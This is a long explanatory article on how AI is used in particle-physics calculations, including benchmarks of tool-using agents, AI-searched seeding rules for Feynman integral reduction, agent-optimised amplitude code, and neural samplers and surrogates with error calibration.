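So roughly one in ten of the experts' answers was wrong. Andreas Karch, who had written one of them, now has the model check one of his old papers a day and gets comments on nearly all of them. As Kagan-Kans describes it, Raju's group re-examined only the answers on which the physicist and the model disagreed, so it would have missed any wrong answer they shared. That is unlikely to have happened often, because both would have had to make the same mistake independently.

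### Do tools add anything a stronger model lacks?

He and colleagues argue that a specialised system will stay useful as models improve, because it contains tested programs, explicit conventions and practical experience that a better general model would still lack. Much of this exists only in the private code of research groups. The alternative view is that tools mainly compensate for weak models and that a strong model can write whatever code it needs.

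The best evidence comes from *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same tasks many times with and without specialised tools. The first set consists of eight decay-width problems with invented particles and deliberately awkward numbers. In one, a scalar of 1240 GeV decays into two fermions of 320 GeV each, with a coupling of 0.87. The formula from the Higgs example, without the colour factor, gives a width of 23.5 GeV. An agent with the wrong sign in the spin sum would get 32.0 GeV. The grading programs test each number to within an order of magnitude, 10% and 1%, so this wrong answer would pass only the first test. For most of the problems, the programs also compare the agent's formula with the correct one at several points.

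Each of three set-ups attempted every problem ten times, for a total of 240 trials:

| Set-up | Trials with everything correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with general coding tools | 6 of 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with symbolic tools as well | 63 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 with general coding tools | 80 of 80 |

The weaker model was much more accurate with the symbolic tools, which build on the diagram forms of *Agentic Diagrammatica*. Of the numbers it delivered, 156 of 168 were accurate to 1% with the tools, compared with 32 of 170 without them. Some of this improvement may be due to the instructions that came with the tools. But the stronger model did better without the tools than the weaker one did with them, so for these problems the tools added nothing that a stronger model lacked. Menzo and colleagues left two further problems out of the comparison because the tools did not support them.

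The second task was much longer. It involved a hypothetical particle that interacts only with muons, is produced when other particles decay at the LHC, and flies more than 100 metres before decaying inside a detector. The agents had to predict how many such decays the detector would record for various particle masses and couplings. They had to work out which particles could produce the new one, simulate how many of those particles fly forward, and follow each new particle through the apparatus. Four systems, based on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, each made five attempts with specialised tools and five without.

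Here the tools helped all of them, including GPT-5.5, which had needed no help with decay widths. With tools, all 20 attempts came within a factor of 1.5 of the reference on the main results, compared with only 6 of 20 without. The typical error in the predicted number of decays was 2–5% with tools and ranged from 30% to a factor of nine without them, depending on the system. The tools did not consistently improve the accuracy of the largest coupling that the detector could still probe.

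This seems to support He and colleagues, but the tools and the reference answers share some of their code. The prompt was supposed to define a unique answer, yet it left the agents to decide some things, such as how to combine two kinds of simulated collisions without counting anything twice. An agent that uses the tools makes the same choices as the reference, whether or not they are the best ones. The results are therefore strong evidence that tools make agents agree with the reference and with each other, but weaker evidence that tools make agents correct. Having an independent group calculate the same reference answers would help to settle this.

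It would also help to test the tools separately from the knowledge they contain. Menzo and colleagues' framework can give an agent written formulas or intermediate results instead of tools. If a strong model did as well with a few pages of notes as with the tools, the benefit would come from the recorded knowledge, and the tools would matter mainly for cost and convenience. Newer models may need less of either, but the trials didn't include GPT-6 Astra or anything later.

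Shared tools make a model's work easier to check, even if the model can do without them. With tools, the agents wrote 1.8 to 4.4 times less analysis code on average, and the main steps appeared in the record as named operations that people had already tested. But in preliminary runs of the collider task, the GPT models ignored the tools until Menzo and colleagues added a note that they were available and preferable. Lundstrum repeatedly had to correct the same habit in Claude.

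## Can AI find cheaper ways to do an exact calculation?

The tools in *HEPTABENCH* help a model carry out a method physicists already have, but AI can also search for one that needs less computation. Physicists have tried this mostly on integration-by-parts reduction, the computationally intensive step that expresses a large set of loop integrals in terms of a few master integrals.

### How one integral gives another

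The simplest loop integral has one loop and one mass:

I(a) = ∫ dᵈk / (k² + m²)ᵃ

Here k is the loop momentum, which has d components, and a is a whole number. Integration by parts links the integrals for different a, so nobody has to compute each one separately. The integral of a derivative over all space depends only on what happens at infinity. For the vector k/(k² + m²)ᵃ, the contribution from infinity is zero if 2a is larger than d, and theorists define the integrals so that the same rule holds for smaller a. The divergence of this vector therefore integrates to zero:

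0 = d I(a) − 2a ∫ dᵈk k² / (k² + m²)ᵃ⁺¹

Writing the k² in the numerator as (k² + m²) − m² turns the last integral into I(a) − m² I(a+1), and so

I(a+1) = (2a − d)/(2a m²) × I(a)

In three dimensions with a = 2, the factor is 1/(4m²). Direct integration gives I(2) = π²/m and I(3) = π²/(4m³), which agrees. Applying the formula repeatedly reduces every I(a) to a multiple of I(1), the only master integral in this family.

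Larger families have several master integrals. Physicists can choose which ones to use, much as they can choose coordinate axes. *Agent-guided construction of Feynman integral bases* (2026) applies agents to that choice, but most of the AI work is about how to reach the master integrals.

### Which equations to write down

In a multi-loop diagram, each internal line contributes a factor called a propagator to the denominator, and each propagator has its own exponent. A negative exponent puts the factor in the numerator. Integration by parts again gives equations between integrals whose exponents differ by one, but physicists can rarely solve them for all exponents at once. Instead they use the Laporta algorithm, published in 2000. A program inserts specific sets of whole numbers, called seeds, for the exponents and solves the resulting linear equations by elimination.

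A one-loop diagram with two massless propagators, known as a bubble, shows how much the seed matters. If the momentum flowing through it has square 1, one of its equations is

0 = (d − 2a − b) I(a,b) − b I(a−1,b+1) + b I(a,b+1)

and I(a,b) is zero if either exponent is zero. Suppose a physicist needs I(1,2). The seed a = b = 1 gives I(1,2) = (3 − d) I(1,1), which finishes the job because I(1,1) is the master integral. The seed a = b = 5 gives

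0 = (d − 15) I(5,5) − 5 I(4,6) + 5 I(5,6)

This equation is just as true, but it is useless for finding I(1,2).

With two exponents, it is practical to include every seed up to some size. But according to Wilhelm, the hardest current problems have 22 exponents, and under Laporta's original rule the number of equations then grows as the 22nd power of that size. Doubling the number of equations can multiply the work of solving them by eight, although good programs do much better when most coefficients are zero. With too few seeds, however, the program can't express some integrals in terms of the master integrals.

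Physicists therefore developed rules of thumb for choosing seeds. von Hippel and Wilhelm (2025), in *Refining Integration-by-Parts Reduction of Feynman Integrals with Machine Learning*, compared several on a two-loop integral with six propagators, one numerator factor to the third power, and 16 master integrals in its family:

| Rule | Seeds |
|---|---|
| Limit only the total powers in numerator and denominator | 14,588 |
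| Also limit repeated propagators (Laporta's "golden rule") | 2,148 |
| Also allow fewer numerator factors when propagators are missing (2023–24) | 92 |
| Best rule from the program search | 88 |

People had already found nearly all of the saving before anyone applied AI to the problem. The 2023–24 rule cut the number of seeds by a factor of 23, and the AI search removed four more seeds.

### Evolving a rule

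Von Hippel, who later set the nine-loop challenge, and Wilhelm used FunSearch, a method that evolves short programs with the help of a language model. Here each program takes a seed and decides whether to include it. The language model reads two earlier programs, ordered by their scores, and writes a third. A standard reduction program then tries to solve the equations from the chosen seeds. The score is minus the number of seeds, with a large penalty if the reduction is incomplete. (An empty list is the cheapest way to fail, so in some runs von Hippel and Wilhelm doubled the penalty for it, with little effect.)

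Von Hippel and Wilhelm started from the golden rule and its 2,148 seeds. After 16 hours the search had reached 214 seeds. After another 22 hours it had found a program with 92 seeds, equivalent to the best human rule. A further 24 hours brought the number down to 88. The search used Code Llama, a small language model released in August 2023. The earliest source they cite for the human rule is a talk from that December, so the model probably hadn't memorised the rule.

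The programs were odd to read. One accepted a seed only if no more than four of its exponents were even, a condition with no physical meaning. In the program with 92 seeds, a comment describes a variable as the number of nonzero exponents, but the code adds up the exponents. A limit on that sum reproduces the human rule, so the mistaken comment didn't matter.

These oddities turned out to be informative. Von Hippel and Wilhelm noticed that the successful programs used a few totals and counts and ignored the individual exponents. They gave ten such quantities to an older kind of genetic programming that uses no language model, and it found a rule with 88 seeds in eight hours or less. After simplification, one version reads

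4S + N > 15R + 12

where S is the sum of all exponents, N is the number of negative ones and R is the sum of those above 1. The target integral has S = 3, N = 1 and R = 0, so it passes with 13 against 12. A seed with three propagators and no numerator has S = 3 and N = 0, so it fails with 12 against 12. Dropping those seeds is the whole improvement over the human rule.

Von Hippel and Wilhelm don't know whether the extra condition works for other integrals or only for this one. The language model also needed a good starting program. When they gave it an almost empty program instead of the golden rule, it got stuck at 476 seeds.

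### From a bubble to five loops

In the same month, a group in Beijing and Zurich used FunSearch to look for a rule that chooses seeds according to the target integral (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable AI-assisted Optimization for Feynman Integral Reduction*). They ran the search on the massless bubble, whose two exponents can serve as grid coordinates, with the master integral near the origin and the target further out. The best programs gave priority to seeds close to both, and the group condensed these programs into a formula for any number of exponents. In its simplest form, the formula adds a seed's distance from the origin to its distance from the target and keeps the seeds with the smallest sums, which fill an ellipse on the grid.

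For the target I(15,10), the seed (8,5) lies almost on the straight line from the target to the origin, and its distances to those two points add up to 18.0. For the seed (2,20), the distances add up to 36.5, so it comes late in the new order. Laporta's rule accepts both seeds because it uses only the total of the exponents, and their totals of 13 and 22 are below the target's 25. For this target, the new order cut the number of seeds needed by about a factor of five.

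Song and colleagues then applied the formula to five-loop integrals with 20 exponents, without running the search again. In the best case it needed 7,109 seeds, while the standard rule needed 21.7 million, 3,058 times as many. The standard calculation ran out of memory at 400 gigabytes, while the new one took less than two minutes on a laptop.

That target was unusually favourable, because it had few propagators and several of them were repeated. For the simplest targets with all propagators present, the formula saved almost nothing. In a harder family of five-loop integrals, it saved nothing on four of the eight targets, so the program used the standard seeds. The time saved didn't always match the reduction in seeds. One target needed 7.8 times fewer seeds, but each solution was only 1.7 times faster.

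A real calculation also needs many integrals at once. In the test closest to this, with 955 targets, the formula halved the number of seeds. The program took 948 seconds instead of 2,734 to work out which equations it needed. It then solved the equations for one set of numerical values after another, taking 13.3 seconds per set instead of 14.1. A full result requires many such solutions, so the total time saved could be close to 6%.

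### A thin tube of seeds

An ellipse still contains many seeds that a reduction can do without. Berman, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient AI-Inspired Reduction of Feynman Integrals via Tube Seeding*, found that a narrow path from the target to the master integrals is enough. They began with a bubble whose propagators have equal masses and tried three kinds of search:

- In reinforcement learning, a network chose one equation at a time and lost points for every arithmetic operation. It reduced I(6,6) in 182 operations.
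- An evolutionary search adjusted the 241 parameters of a small network that ranked the seeds. It lowered the number of operations for the same target from 1,478 to 358, in under a minute on a laptop.
- A coding agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, without internet access, wrote a rule for choosing seeds at its first attempt. For I(8,8) it used 29.

All three arrived at thin strips of seeds, though the agent had a hint. Berman and colleagues had asked it for a rule in which the number of seeds grows only in proportion to the exponents, and that requirement nearly describes a strip.

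A strip of seeds works because each small group of equations replaces the current integrals with others slightly closer to the master integrals. Berman and colleagues worked out one such path by hand. It needs 2a + 3b − 5 seeds for I(a,b), which is 17 for I(5,4) and 215 for I(50,40). Laporta's rule would use a triangle of roughly 4,000 seeds for I(50,40).

People can already reduce a bubble without AI, so the more interesting test was a two-loop diagram with five external particles, called the non-planar double pentagon. Its integrals have 11 exponents, eight for propagators and three for numerator factors, and reduce to 113 master integrals. Wilhelm calls it a state-of-the-art problem from two years ago. Searching over all 11 exponents would have been too slow, so Berman and colleagues first ran the evolutionary search on a simpler version in which only the three numerator exponents vary.

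The target had one numerator factor to the 12th power. In 11 minutes, the search cut the number of seeds from 455 to 75 and the arithmetic from 15.2 million operations to about 575,000. When Berman and colleagues plotted the 75 seeds, they saw a tube with five stray points at its base. Those five seeds turned out to be unnecessary. The other 70 followed a pattern that needs 6(n − 2) + 10 seeds for the nth power and also worked for other powers.

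Extending the tube to all 11 exponents was human work. The most direct extension left the reduction incomplete, so Berman and colleagues made the tube wider. They also split the full reduction into 11 smaller ones that can run separately. The table compares the tube with the best standard rule on one of these parts:

| Power of the numerator | Seeds, standard and tube | Solving time | Peak memory |
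|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 876 and 589 | 3.1 s and 2.0 s | 1.0 and 0.9 GiB |
| 8 | 7,359 and 1,282 | 73 s and 5.6 s | 5.0 and 1.5 GiB |
| 12 | 58,396 and 2,206 | 2,766 s and 12 s | 78 and 2.8 GiB |

With the tube, the 40th power took 86 seconds on this part, and the 20th power took about 12 minutes on all 11 parts together. Berman and colleagues consider the second calculation prohibitively difficult with the usual seeds.

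The tube makes little difference at the fifth power. The Standard Model limits how high these powers can go, but they can keep growing in calculations of gravity, so the tube may help most in predictions for gravitational waves. The timings are also for a single set of numerical values. Berman and colleagues, like Song and colleagues, designed their rule for one target at a time. To reduce all the integrals with eight propagators and a total numerator power of 10, they divided the targets into groups, with a separate set of seeds for each. This still took considerably less time and memory than the other leading strategies.

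### Why a bad rule can't give a wrong answer

The tube failed on three of the 11 parts of a harder target, which had all three numerator factors, raised to the powers 8, 6 and 6. Berman and colleagues had tuned the tube's width on one of the other parts, and it was too narrow for these three. In each case the output contained one integral that was not a master integral, so they could see at once that the reduction was incomplete and which integral was responsible. They fixed all three by adding a second, smaller tube, with 1,529 new seeds on top of the original 14,427.

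Nobody had to prove that the tube would work, because a seeding rule only selects equations, and every one of them is true whether or not the selection is good. GPT-5.2 Pro's formula for gluon amplitudes, by contrast, was a claim about the amplitudes and could have been false. With a bad selection of equations, the program runs slowly, runs out of memory or leaves integrals unreduced. Samplers for Monte Carlo have a similar guarantee. This is also why the searches could run without supervision, since a program can score each rule by checking whether the reduction finished and measuring the resources it used.

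An incomplete reduction can be hard to recognise if nobody knows how many master integrals there are, because a leftover integral may look like another master integral. The output is still a correct formula, but longer than necessary. Two complete reductions to the same independent master integrals must give identical coefficients, so physicists can check a new rule against an old one on an integral that both can reduce.

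This guarantee assumes that the program's equations are correct. If the program leaves out a term or gets a sign wrong when it generates them, it will find exact solutions to the wrong equations. Such mistakes are easy to make. In the example equation in von Hippel and Wilhelm's main text, the exponents in the coefficients are numbered from 0, as in Python, but those in the integrals are numbered from 1, so the equation has a₂ where it should have a₃. The appendix gives the correct version, so the misprint probably never reached their code, but a program that contained it would produce wrong coefficients with any choice of seeds. Comparing two seeding rules wouldn't expose the error if both used the same faulty equations. Evaluating a few integrals numerically could, as in the three-dimensional check of I(3) above.

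The other danger comes from finite fields, in which programs keep only remainders after division by a prime. With d = 13 and a = 3, the factor in the one-loop formula is −7/(6m²). If the prime is 7, the numerator becomes zero and I(4) wrongly appears to vanish. If the prime is 11, the numerator becomes 4 and the problem disappears. An accident like this could also make an incomplete set of seeds look complete. Such accidents are very unlikely with the primes of about two billion that programs use in practice, and Berman and colleagues repeated their tests with several primes and several sets of numerical values to rule them out.

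### When the AI rewrites the calculation itself

Seeding is a narrow choice, but Wehlen (2026), in *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations*, reports that algorithms proposed by language models can also speed up the calculation of scattering amplitudes. Gu and Krippendorf (2026), in *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs*, used this kind of search on tree amplitudes. Recursive methods made these manageable long ago, but simulations evaluate them so often that small savings add up. The ATLAS experiment at the LHC is projected to use 17–20% of its future processor budget to generate simulated collisions.

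Gu and Krippendorf's agents can edit every part of an amplitude program, run it, find the slow steps and repair what they break. An outer program keeps the best versions and prompts the agents for further changes. The agents have much more freedom than a seeding rule allows, but the answer is no longer guaranteed to be correct, because a change to the program can change it. Each candidate therefore has to match a trusted program, usually to one part in a million at a handful of test points. A candidate that fails scores zero, however fast it is, and the test stays fixed during the search.

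For one special family of gluon amplitudes, the agents replaced a general recursion with a method suited to that family, which made the program about 800 times faster on average. In another search, covering 20 processes, they cut arithmetic operations by a factor of 48 but running time by only a factor of six. Gu and Krippendorf had deliberately started from simple, largely unoptimised Python programs, so some of these gains were easy to get.

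The evolved program compares less favorably with software physicists already use. For amplitudes with six gluons, it was 277 times faster than the routine tested from Sherpa, a widely used event generator, but 14 times slower than the compiled code MadGraph generates for each process. With four gluons, it was 78 times slower than the MadGraph code, so the gap narrowed as the calculation grew. Gu and Krippendorf have not yet built their program into an event generator, where calculating the amplitude takes only part of the running time.

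The correctness test can also miss a loss of precision. In the search over 20 processes, it used four new points for each process. A wrong formula would almost certainly fail at one of them, but a correct formula can still lose precision in rare configurations, such as two nearly parallel gluons, where large terms almost cancel. A program with this problem could pass at four ordinary points and then fail somewhere among the billions of simulated collisions that an experiment needs. Gu and Krippendorf ran a separate search for ways to rewrite amplitudes with less of this cancellation.

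## Can a neural network replace the slow numerical steps without spoiling the answer?

Like a seeding rule, a learned sampler mainly affects how much computing time a calculation takes, because it only chooses where a program evaluates the exact function. A surrogate replaces that function, so its errors end up in the answer.

### Choosing points or replacing the function

The integral of 3x² from 0 to 1 equals 1. The simplest Monte Carlo program estimates it by drawing values of x uniformly and averaging 3x². The variance of 3x² is 9/5 − 1 = 0.8, so the typical error with N points is √(0.8/N). The program wastes many points near x = 0, where the function contributes almost nothing to the integral.

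Suppose the program instead uses importance sampling, drawing x with probability density 2x, which favours large values. To compensate, it divides each value of the function by the density and averages 3x²/(2x) = 1.5x. The expected result is still exactly 1, but the variance falls to 0.125, so the same precision takes 6.4 times fewer points.

Now suppose that a network replaces 3x² with 2.9x². As the program draws more points, the estimate settles at 2.9/3, or about 0.967, instead of the correct value of 1. With the better sampler, the random error falls below this bias of 0.033 after about 110 points. Drawing more points reduces the random error further but doesn't reduce the bias.

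Samplers can also fail. If the sampling density is zero below x = 1/2, the result is 0.875 instead of 1, and the error can't be detected from the sample. A density of 6x⁵ covers the whole range, so the expected result is still 1. But the program then averages 1/(2x³), which is enormous for the rare small values of x, and the variance is infinite. Most runs would miss those values and come out too low. A learned sampler therefore needs to be compared with an independent calculation, even though it is unbiased in theory.

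### Learned samplers for collider events

Event generators have long used a program called VEGAS, which adapts the sampling density for each variable separately. This works badly when the variables are correlated. If a function of two variables is large only along the diagonal of a square, each variable looks uniform on its own, so VEGAS samples the whole square evenly.

MadNIS, a sampler for the event generator MadGraph, uses neural networks to capture such correlations. It first divides the integral into channels, each suited to one type of diagram, and uses known formulas to place more points where that diagram is large. A normalizing flow then shifts the points further. This network is invertible, so the program can calculate the density of the points exactly and divide by it. A second network adjusts how the integral is divided among the channels. Both networks are trained to minimise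 the variance. The program always evaluates the exact amplitude.

For several years after the first version, *MadNIS* (2022), researchers tested the method on single combinations of incoming and outgoing partons. *MadNIS, Ready for Production at LO* (Heimel, Mattelaer and colleagues, 2026) extended it to complete proton–proton processes at the lowest order, where it will become MadGraph's default.

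Experimenters usually want simulated events that all count equally, because each one then goes through a slow simulation of the detector. The generator produces them by keeping each point with a probability proportional to its weight and discarding the rest. For a pair of top quarks with three jets, VEGAS kept 0.16% of the points, while MadNIS kept 16% after 12 hours of training on a graphics processor.

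Such a long training is worthwhile only for very large samples. The total times below, which include training, follow from the rates that Heimel and colleagues measured for this process:

| Training | Events per second | Time for 1 million events | Time for 100 million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (VEGAS) | 52 | 5.3 hours | 22 days |
| 200 seconds | 830 | 23 minutes | 34 hours |
| 1.4 hours | 4,200 | 1.5 hours | 8 hours |
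| 12 hours | 6,700 | 12 hours | 16 hours |

Users must retrain the sampler whenever they change the process, the cuts or the theory's parameters. With three jets, MadNIS overtakes VEGAS after about 6,000 events, but with one jet it needs 9 million because VEGAS already does well there.

Across 14 processes, long training runs made event generation between 1.27 and 247 times faster, not counting training time. The gain was largest for a lepton pair with three jets, but only a factor of 2.1 with two jets. It was smallest for top quarks that decay to leptons, where the formulas already placed the points well.

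To check the results, Heimel and colleagues compared a million events for each of two processes with larger samples from the older version of MadGraph. The differences were no larger than chance would produce, even in the rare high-energy tails.

### Surrogates for loop corrections

A sampler reduces the number of evaluations but doesn't make each one faster. In the next-to-leading-order calculations in *MadNIS at NLO* (De Crescenzo, Mariño Villadamigo and colleagues, 2026), one-loop amplitudes took up 95% of the evaluation time for an electron and a positron producing three jets, and 98% for four jets. The researchers trained a small network, with three layers of 128 nodes, to replace these amplitudes.

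The network predicts the ratio of the loop correction to the tree-level result. This ratio varies far less than the amplitudes, which span five to seven orders of magnitude, and the program can quickly calculate the tree-level part exactly. The median error was about one part in a million for three jets and one in 10,000 for four. The network was 70 times faster than the exact loop calculation for three jets and 600 times faster for four.

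Processes with an extra outgoing particle were harder, with median errors of 1% and 4%. The worst problems arise when that particle has very little energy or flies alongside another one. There the program cancels the infinities by subtracting two nearly equal terms. If the terms are 1.001 and 1, and a surrogate gets each right to 0.1% with unrelated errors, the error in the difference can be as large as the difference itself. De Crescenzo and colleagues therefore kept the exact amplitudes wherever a subtraction was active, and made those regions smaller so that the surrogate could handle about 40% of the points for three jets and 65% for four.

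A learned sampler reduced the number of points needed by another factor of three to four. Together, the networks cut the evaluation time for a given precision by factors of 110 and 680. These speedups exclude training time, and in the current code sampling takes longer than evaluating the surrogates, so the actual saving is smaller.

For four jets, the cross-section was 0.08738 ± 0.00015 picobarn with the surrogates and 0.08729 ± 0.00015 picobarn with exact amplitudes. The surrogates' bias is too small to see at this sample size, but unlike the random error, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

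A few exact evaluations can remove the bias. In the toy example, a program can integrate 2.9x² quickly, then evaluate the exact function at 100 uniformly drawn points to estimate the integral of the missing 0.1x². The resulting error is about 0.003, compared with about 0.09 if the same 100 exact values were used without the surrogate. MadGraph already corrects a simpler, grid-based surrogate this way.

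### Accepting or rejecting events with the exact function

Experiments need individual events, and correcting an average doesn't correct those. *Unweighting multijet event generation using factorisation-aware neural networks* (2023) describes a procedure for individual events that uses two rounds of rejection.

Suppose a program has to produce values of x between 0 and 1, distributed as 3x². It can draw x uniformly and keep it with probability x², which takes three exact evaluations per accepted value on average. With the fast surrogate 2x, the program first keeps x with probability x. It then evaluates the exact function only for the remaining values and divides by the surrogate, which gives 1.5x. This ratio is at most 1.5, so the program keeps each remaining value with probability 1.5x/1.5 = x. The overall probability is again x², so the distribution is exact even though the surrogate has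 the wrong shape, and the program needs only 1.5 exact evaluations per accepted value on average. With the surrogate 2.9x², the ratio is constant, so the program keeps every remaining value and needs only one exact evaluation for each.

The surrogate's worst underestimate determines how many points the second round rejects. If the exact function is ten times the surrogate at some rare point, ordinary points, where the two agree, survive the second round only one time in ten. Physicists avoid much of this loss by setting a lower maximum for the ratio of exact function to surrogate and giving the few points above it extra weight.

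Herrmann, Janßen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating multijet-merged event generation with neural network matrix element surrogates*, applied the procedure to the production of a Z boson with up to six jets. With six jets, the ordinary method kept only about one point in 6,300. Before training the networks, they estimated the processor time per event, assuming that 30% of the survivors would pass the second round:

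| Method, six jets | Time per event |
|---|---|
| Exact, summing over all colours of the quarks and gluons | 53 minutes |
| Exact, choosing colours at random | 20 minutes |
| Surrogate, then exact check | 6.5 minutes |

Almost all of the 6.5 minutes goes into generating and testing points, so a faster surrogate would hardly help. With four jets or fewer, the exact amplitude is so quick to compute that the surrogate would slow the program down.

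In the full simulation, Herrmann and colleagues used networks only for the five- and six-jet processes that take the most computing time, and the total time fell by more than a factor of 10. A speed-up means little unless it is measured against the best exact method available. Earlier tests had reported factors between 16 and 350, but those were for single processes and compared with a slower exact program.

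This correction still requires at least one exact evaluation per event. In the two-loop calculations for Higgs pairs that Febres Cordero and colleagues surveyed, each evaluation typically took two hours, so a million events would take two million hours. Physicists would like to use the surrogate alone in such cases, but then they need to know how large its errors are.

### Are the predicted errors right?

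Many surrogates output both an amplitude and an estimate σ of its error. If the prediction is off by d at a training point, the training minimises

d²/(2σ²) + ln σ

A small σ makes the first term large, and a large σ makes the second term large. The sum is smallest when σ equals |d|, so the best σ matches the typical size of the network's errors at similar points.

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of the exact values should lie within σ of the prediction. The fraction that does is called the coverage. But an overall coverage of 68% can hide serious failures. If the coverage is 70% for 95% of the points and only 30% for the rest, the average is still 68%.

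*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (Dubey, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simple case, a quark and an antiquark that produce a Z boson and a gluon. The typical error was only about one part in 100,000. At total energies below about 200 GeV, the estimated errors were much too large, so coverage was 100%. Above 600 GeV, where training points were sparse, coverage fell below 50% in places. Searches for new particles often depend on this high-energy region.

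Conformal prediction, a standard remedy, sets aside some exact values that the network has never seen and rescales the error bars until they contain 68% of those values. This guarantees the right coverage on average for new points of the same kind. But most of the test points had low energies, where the error bars were too wide, so the correction shrank all the error bars and made the coverage in the tail even worse.

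Dubey and colleagues then calculated a separate correction in each of ten energy ranges, using 100 new exact values per range, and interpolated between them. An overall rescaling restored the guarantee. With this method, which they call FALCON, coverage stayed close to 68% up to energies where there were too few test points to tell. When they also divided the events by angle, coverage was still uneven at high energies. In a variant with no new exact values above 1,100 GeV, coverage dropped above that energy, so someone still has to choose where to compute the exact values.

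Even correct error bars for single points don't give the error of a cross-section, which also depends on how the errors at different points are correlated. If 10,000 predictions are each off by 1% and the errors are unrelated, their average is off by about 0.01%, but if all of them are 1% too low, the average is also 1% too low. For the surrogate 2.9x², an error bar of 3.3% would be right at every point, but averaging wouldn't reduce the error at all. *Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes* (2025) calls information about these correlations essential for cross-sections. It uses its own network's σ only as a rough guide to reliability and to give difficult points less weight in training.

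### Where exact values are scarce

A network with a small typical error can still make a few useless predictions. In *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, Bahl, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 80,000 one-loop amplitudes for two gluons producing a pair of Higgs bosons. Most predictions were accurate to about one part in a million, but the worst were off by around 100 times the correct value.

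Nearly all of the bad predictions were at energies too low to produce a pair of top quarks, where the amplitude drops steeply. The training points were spread evenly over the square of the energy, up to 10 TeV, so only about 45 of the 80,000 fell in this region. Replacing 10,000 of the ordinary points with low-energy ones reduced the largest errors almost a thousandfold. The predicted errors were already larger in this region before the change, so they could have served as a warning.

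In a process with more particles, it is harder to see where a network fails. For the production of a Higgs boson with two top quarks, Bahl and colleagues used a clustering program to group the 5% of points with the largest errors. At one loop, about 88% of these points belonged to two groups, in which a top quark flies along the beam in one direction or the other. They then generated extra training points where the errors were large, which reduced the mean error at tree level from 0.055% to 0.023%. At one loop, the improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. The method can't find a problem in a region that the first set of points missed completely, because it only adds points near existing ones.

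Surrogates would save the most time at two loops, but training data are also hardest to get there. For Higgs pairs, Bahl and colleagues had only 6,320 two-loop values. With so few, the network was only slightly more accurate than ordinary interpolation on a grid. But it did provide error estimates, which had almost perfect coverage once the assumed distribution of errors allowed for more large outliers than a bell curve does.

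Checking such estimates region by region would take a lot of computation. FALCON used 5,000 exact values for its overall rescaling and 1,000 for the ten energy ranges, which together are nearly as many as in the whole two-loop data set. About 500 would have been enough for the rescaling, but even that would bring the total to 1,500, about a quarter of the data set.

A network's σ also covers only some of the possible errors. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) explains that σ reflects noise in the data and the limits of the network, while error from a lack of training data needs a separate estimate. One option is to train several networks and see where they disagree, though similar networks can agree on a wrong value. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025) found that this method and two others detected gaps in the training data.

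### A learned action on a grid

An imperfect network can do less harm in simulations of quarks and gluons on a four-dimensional grid in space and time. A formula called the action assigns a number S to each configuration of the fields, and the program draws configurations with probability proportional to e⁻ˢ. Many different actions lead to the same physics as the grid becomes infinitely fine, but some give much larger errors than others on a coarse grid.

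Suppose the true value of some quantity is 1 and a simple action gives 1 + 0.4a² on a four-dimensional grid with spacing a. The result is 1.4 at a = 1 and 1.025 at a = 1/4, but the finer grid needs 4⁴ = 256 times as many points. Computing time rises even faster, because successive configurations become more alike and the program takes longer to produce a really new one. With an action that gave 1 + 0.02a², the result would already be 1.02 at a = 1.

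Physicists have known for about thirty years of actions with this kind of advantage, called fixed-point actions. With a fixed-point action, the grid causes no error for fields that solve the classical equations of motion. But physicists can define these actions only indirectly, and writing one down accurately takes hundreds of thousands of parameters, according to TU Wien's *Artificial intelligence makes quantum field theories computable*.

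A group from Vienna, Bern and California trained neural networks to represent the fixed point action. In *Fixed point actions from convolutional neural networks* (2023), Holland, Ipp and colleagues reported that the networks were much more accurate than older formulas. *Machine learning a fixed point action for SU(3) gauge theory* (Holland, Ipp and colleagues, 2024) obtained an action for gluons without quarks in four dimensions. The networks satisfy gauge invariance exactly, whatever their parameters are. This matters because an action that broke the symmetry might not lead to the right theory on any grid.

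An error in the learned action makes results on coarse grids less accurate, but it shouldn't change the value that results approach as the grid gets finer, as long as the action keeps the right symmetries and connects only nearby points. Researchers can test this by repeating the simulation with several grid spacings and checking that the results approach the same value as those from a conventional action. TU Wien describes the errors on coarse grids as remarkably small. The time saved by using a coarse grid depends on how much slower the network is to evaluate than a simple formula.

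### Crystals and tensor trains

The properties of a material at a given temperature also depend on an integral over many variables. For a crystal, physicists integrate e^(−E/kT) over the positions of all the atoms, where E is the potential energy, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. A crystal of 100 atoms has 300 coordinates, so a grid with ten values for each would have 10³⁰⁰ points.

A method called THOR makes such integrals manageable, mainly through tensor algebra. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Truong, Nebgen and colleagues (2025) treat the values on the grid as a giant table and write it as a tensor train, which has one small matrix for each value of each coordinate. To look up an entry, the program multiplies the matrices for its coordinates. If the matrices are 20 by 20, storing the whole table takes 1.2 million numbers.

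Writing the entries as products makes them easier to sum. In the simplest case, where every entry is a product g(x)h(y) and x and y each take ten values, the sum of all 100 entries equals the sum of the g values times the sum of the h values. With a tensor train, the program likewise adds the ten matrices for each coordinate, then multiplies the 300 sums. It doesn't have to build the full table, because cross interpolation constructs the matrices from a small selection of entries.

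None of these steps involves training a network. Physicists can check the result by enlarging the matrices until the result stops changing, and by comparing the tensor train with entries that the interpolation didn't use. As with a sampler, they could still miss a narrow peak between the selected entries.

A neural network can supply the energy E, because the method works with any function that returns an energy. The network can be trained on quantum-mechanical calculations for small groups of atoms. It is a surrogate, so more accurate integration can't correct its errors, just as more sample points can't turn 2.9x² into 3x².

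## What can experiment confirm?

The checks described so far compare a calculation with other mathematics or other programs. Physicists can also compare it with a measurement, but this is often a poor way to find mistakes, because several uncertain steps lie between an amplitude and the events a detector records.

### From an amplitude to a count

When two protons collide, the expected number of events of a given kind is

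N = L × ε × Σ ∫ dx₁ dx₂ fᵢ(x₁) fⱼ(x₂) σᵢⱼ(x₁, x₂)

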